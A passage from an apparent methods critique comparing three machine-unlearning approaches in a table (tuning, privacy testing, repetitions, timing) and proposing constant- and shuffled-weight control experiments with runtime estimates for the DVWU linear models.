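| Equal tuning | Newton step has no step size to tune | No, IMU has an extra setting | Settings tuned for the full sets |
| Same trainable layers | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
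| Per-example privacy | No | No | No, the attack gives only an average |
| Utility at matched privacy | No | Only at similar forget accuracy, in one test | No |
| Repetition | 100 runs | 10 seeds for random deletions of 10% | 3 runs for accuracy |
| Valuation time included | Apparently not | Yes | No |

None of the three includes a constant smaller weight or reversed weights, though both controls require only changing the weights in the existing update. DVWU's linear models would be a good place to start because they run quickly. At 0.0053 seconds per update, repeating all 15 rounds of all 100 runs with 99 different shuffles would take about 13 minutes. Retraining its logistic regression takes 0.0176 seconds, so 10,000 retrained models for a per-example attack would take about three minutes. These models have a single best solution, so the experimenter would have to vary the training sample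 instead of the random seed. Retraining neural networks would take far more computation, so it would make sense to test the constant and shuffled weights first and postpone the more demanding privacy tests if either matches the value-based weights.
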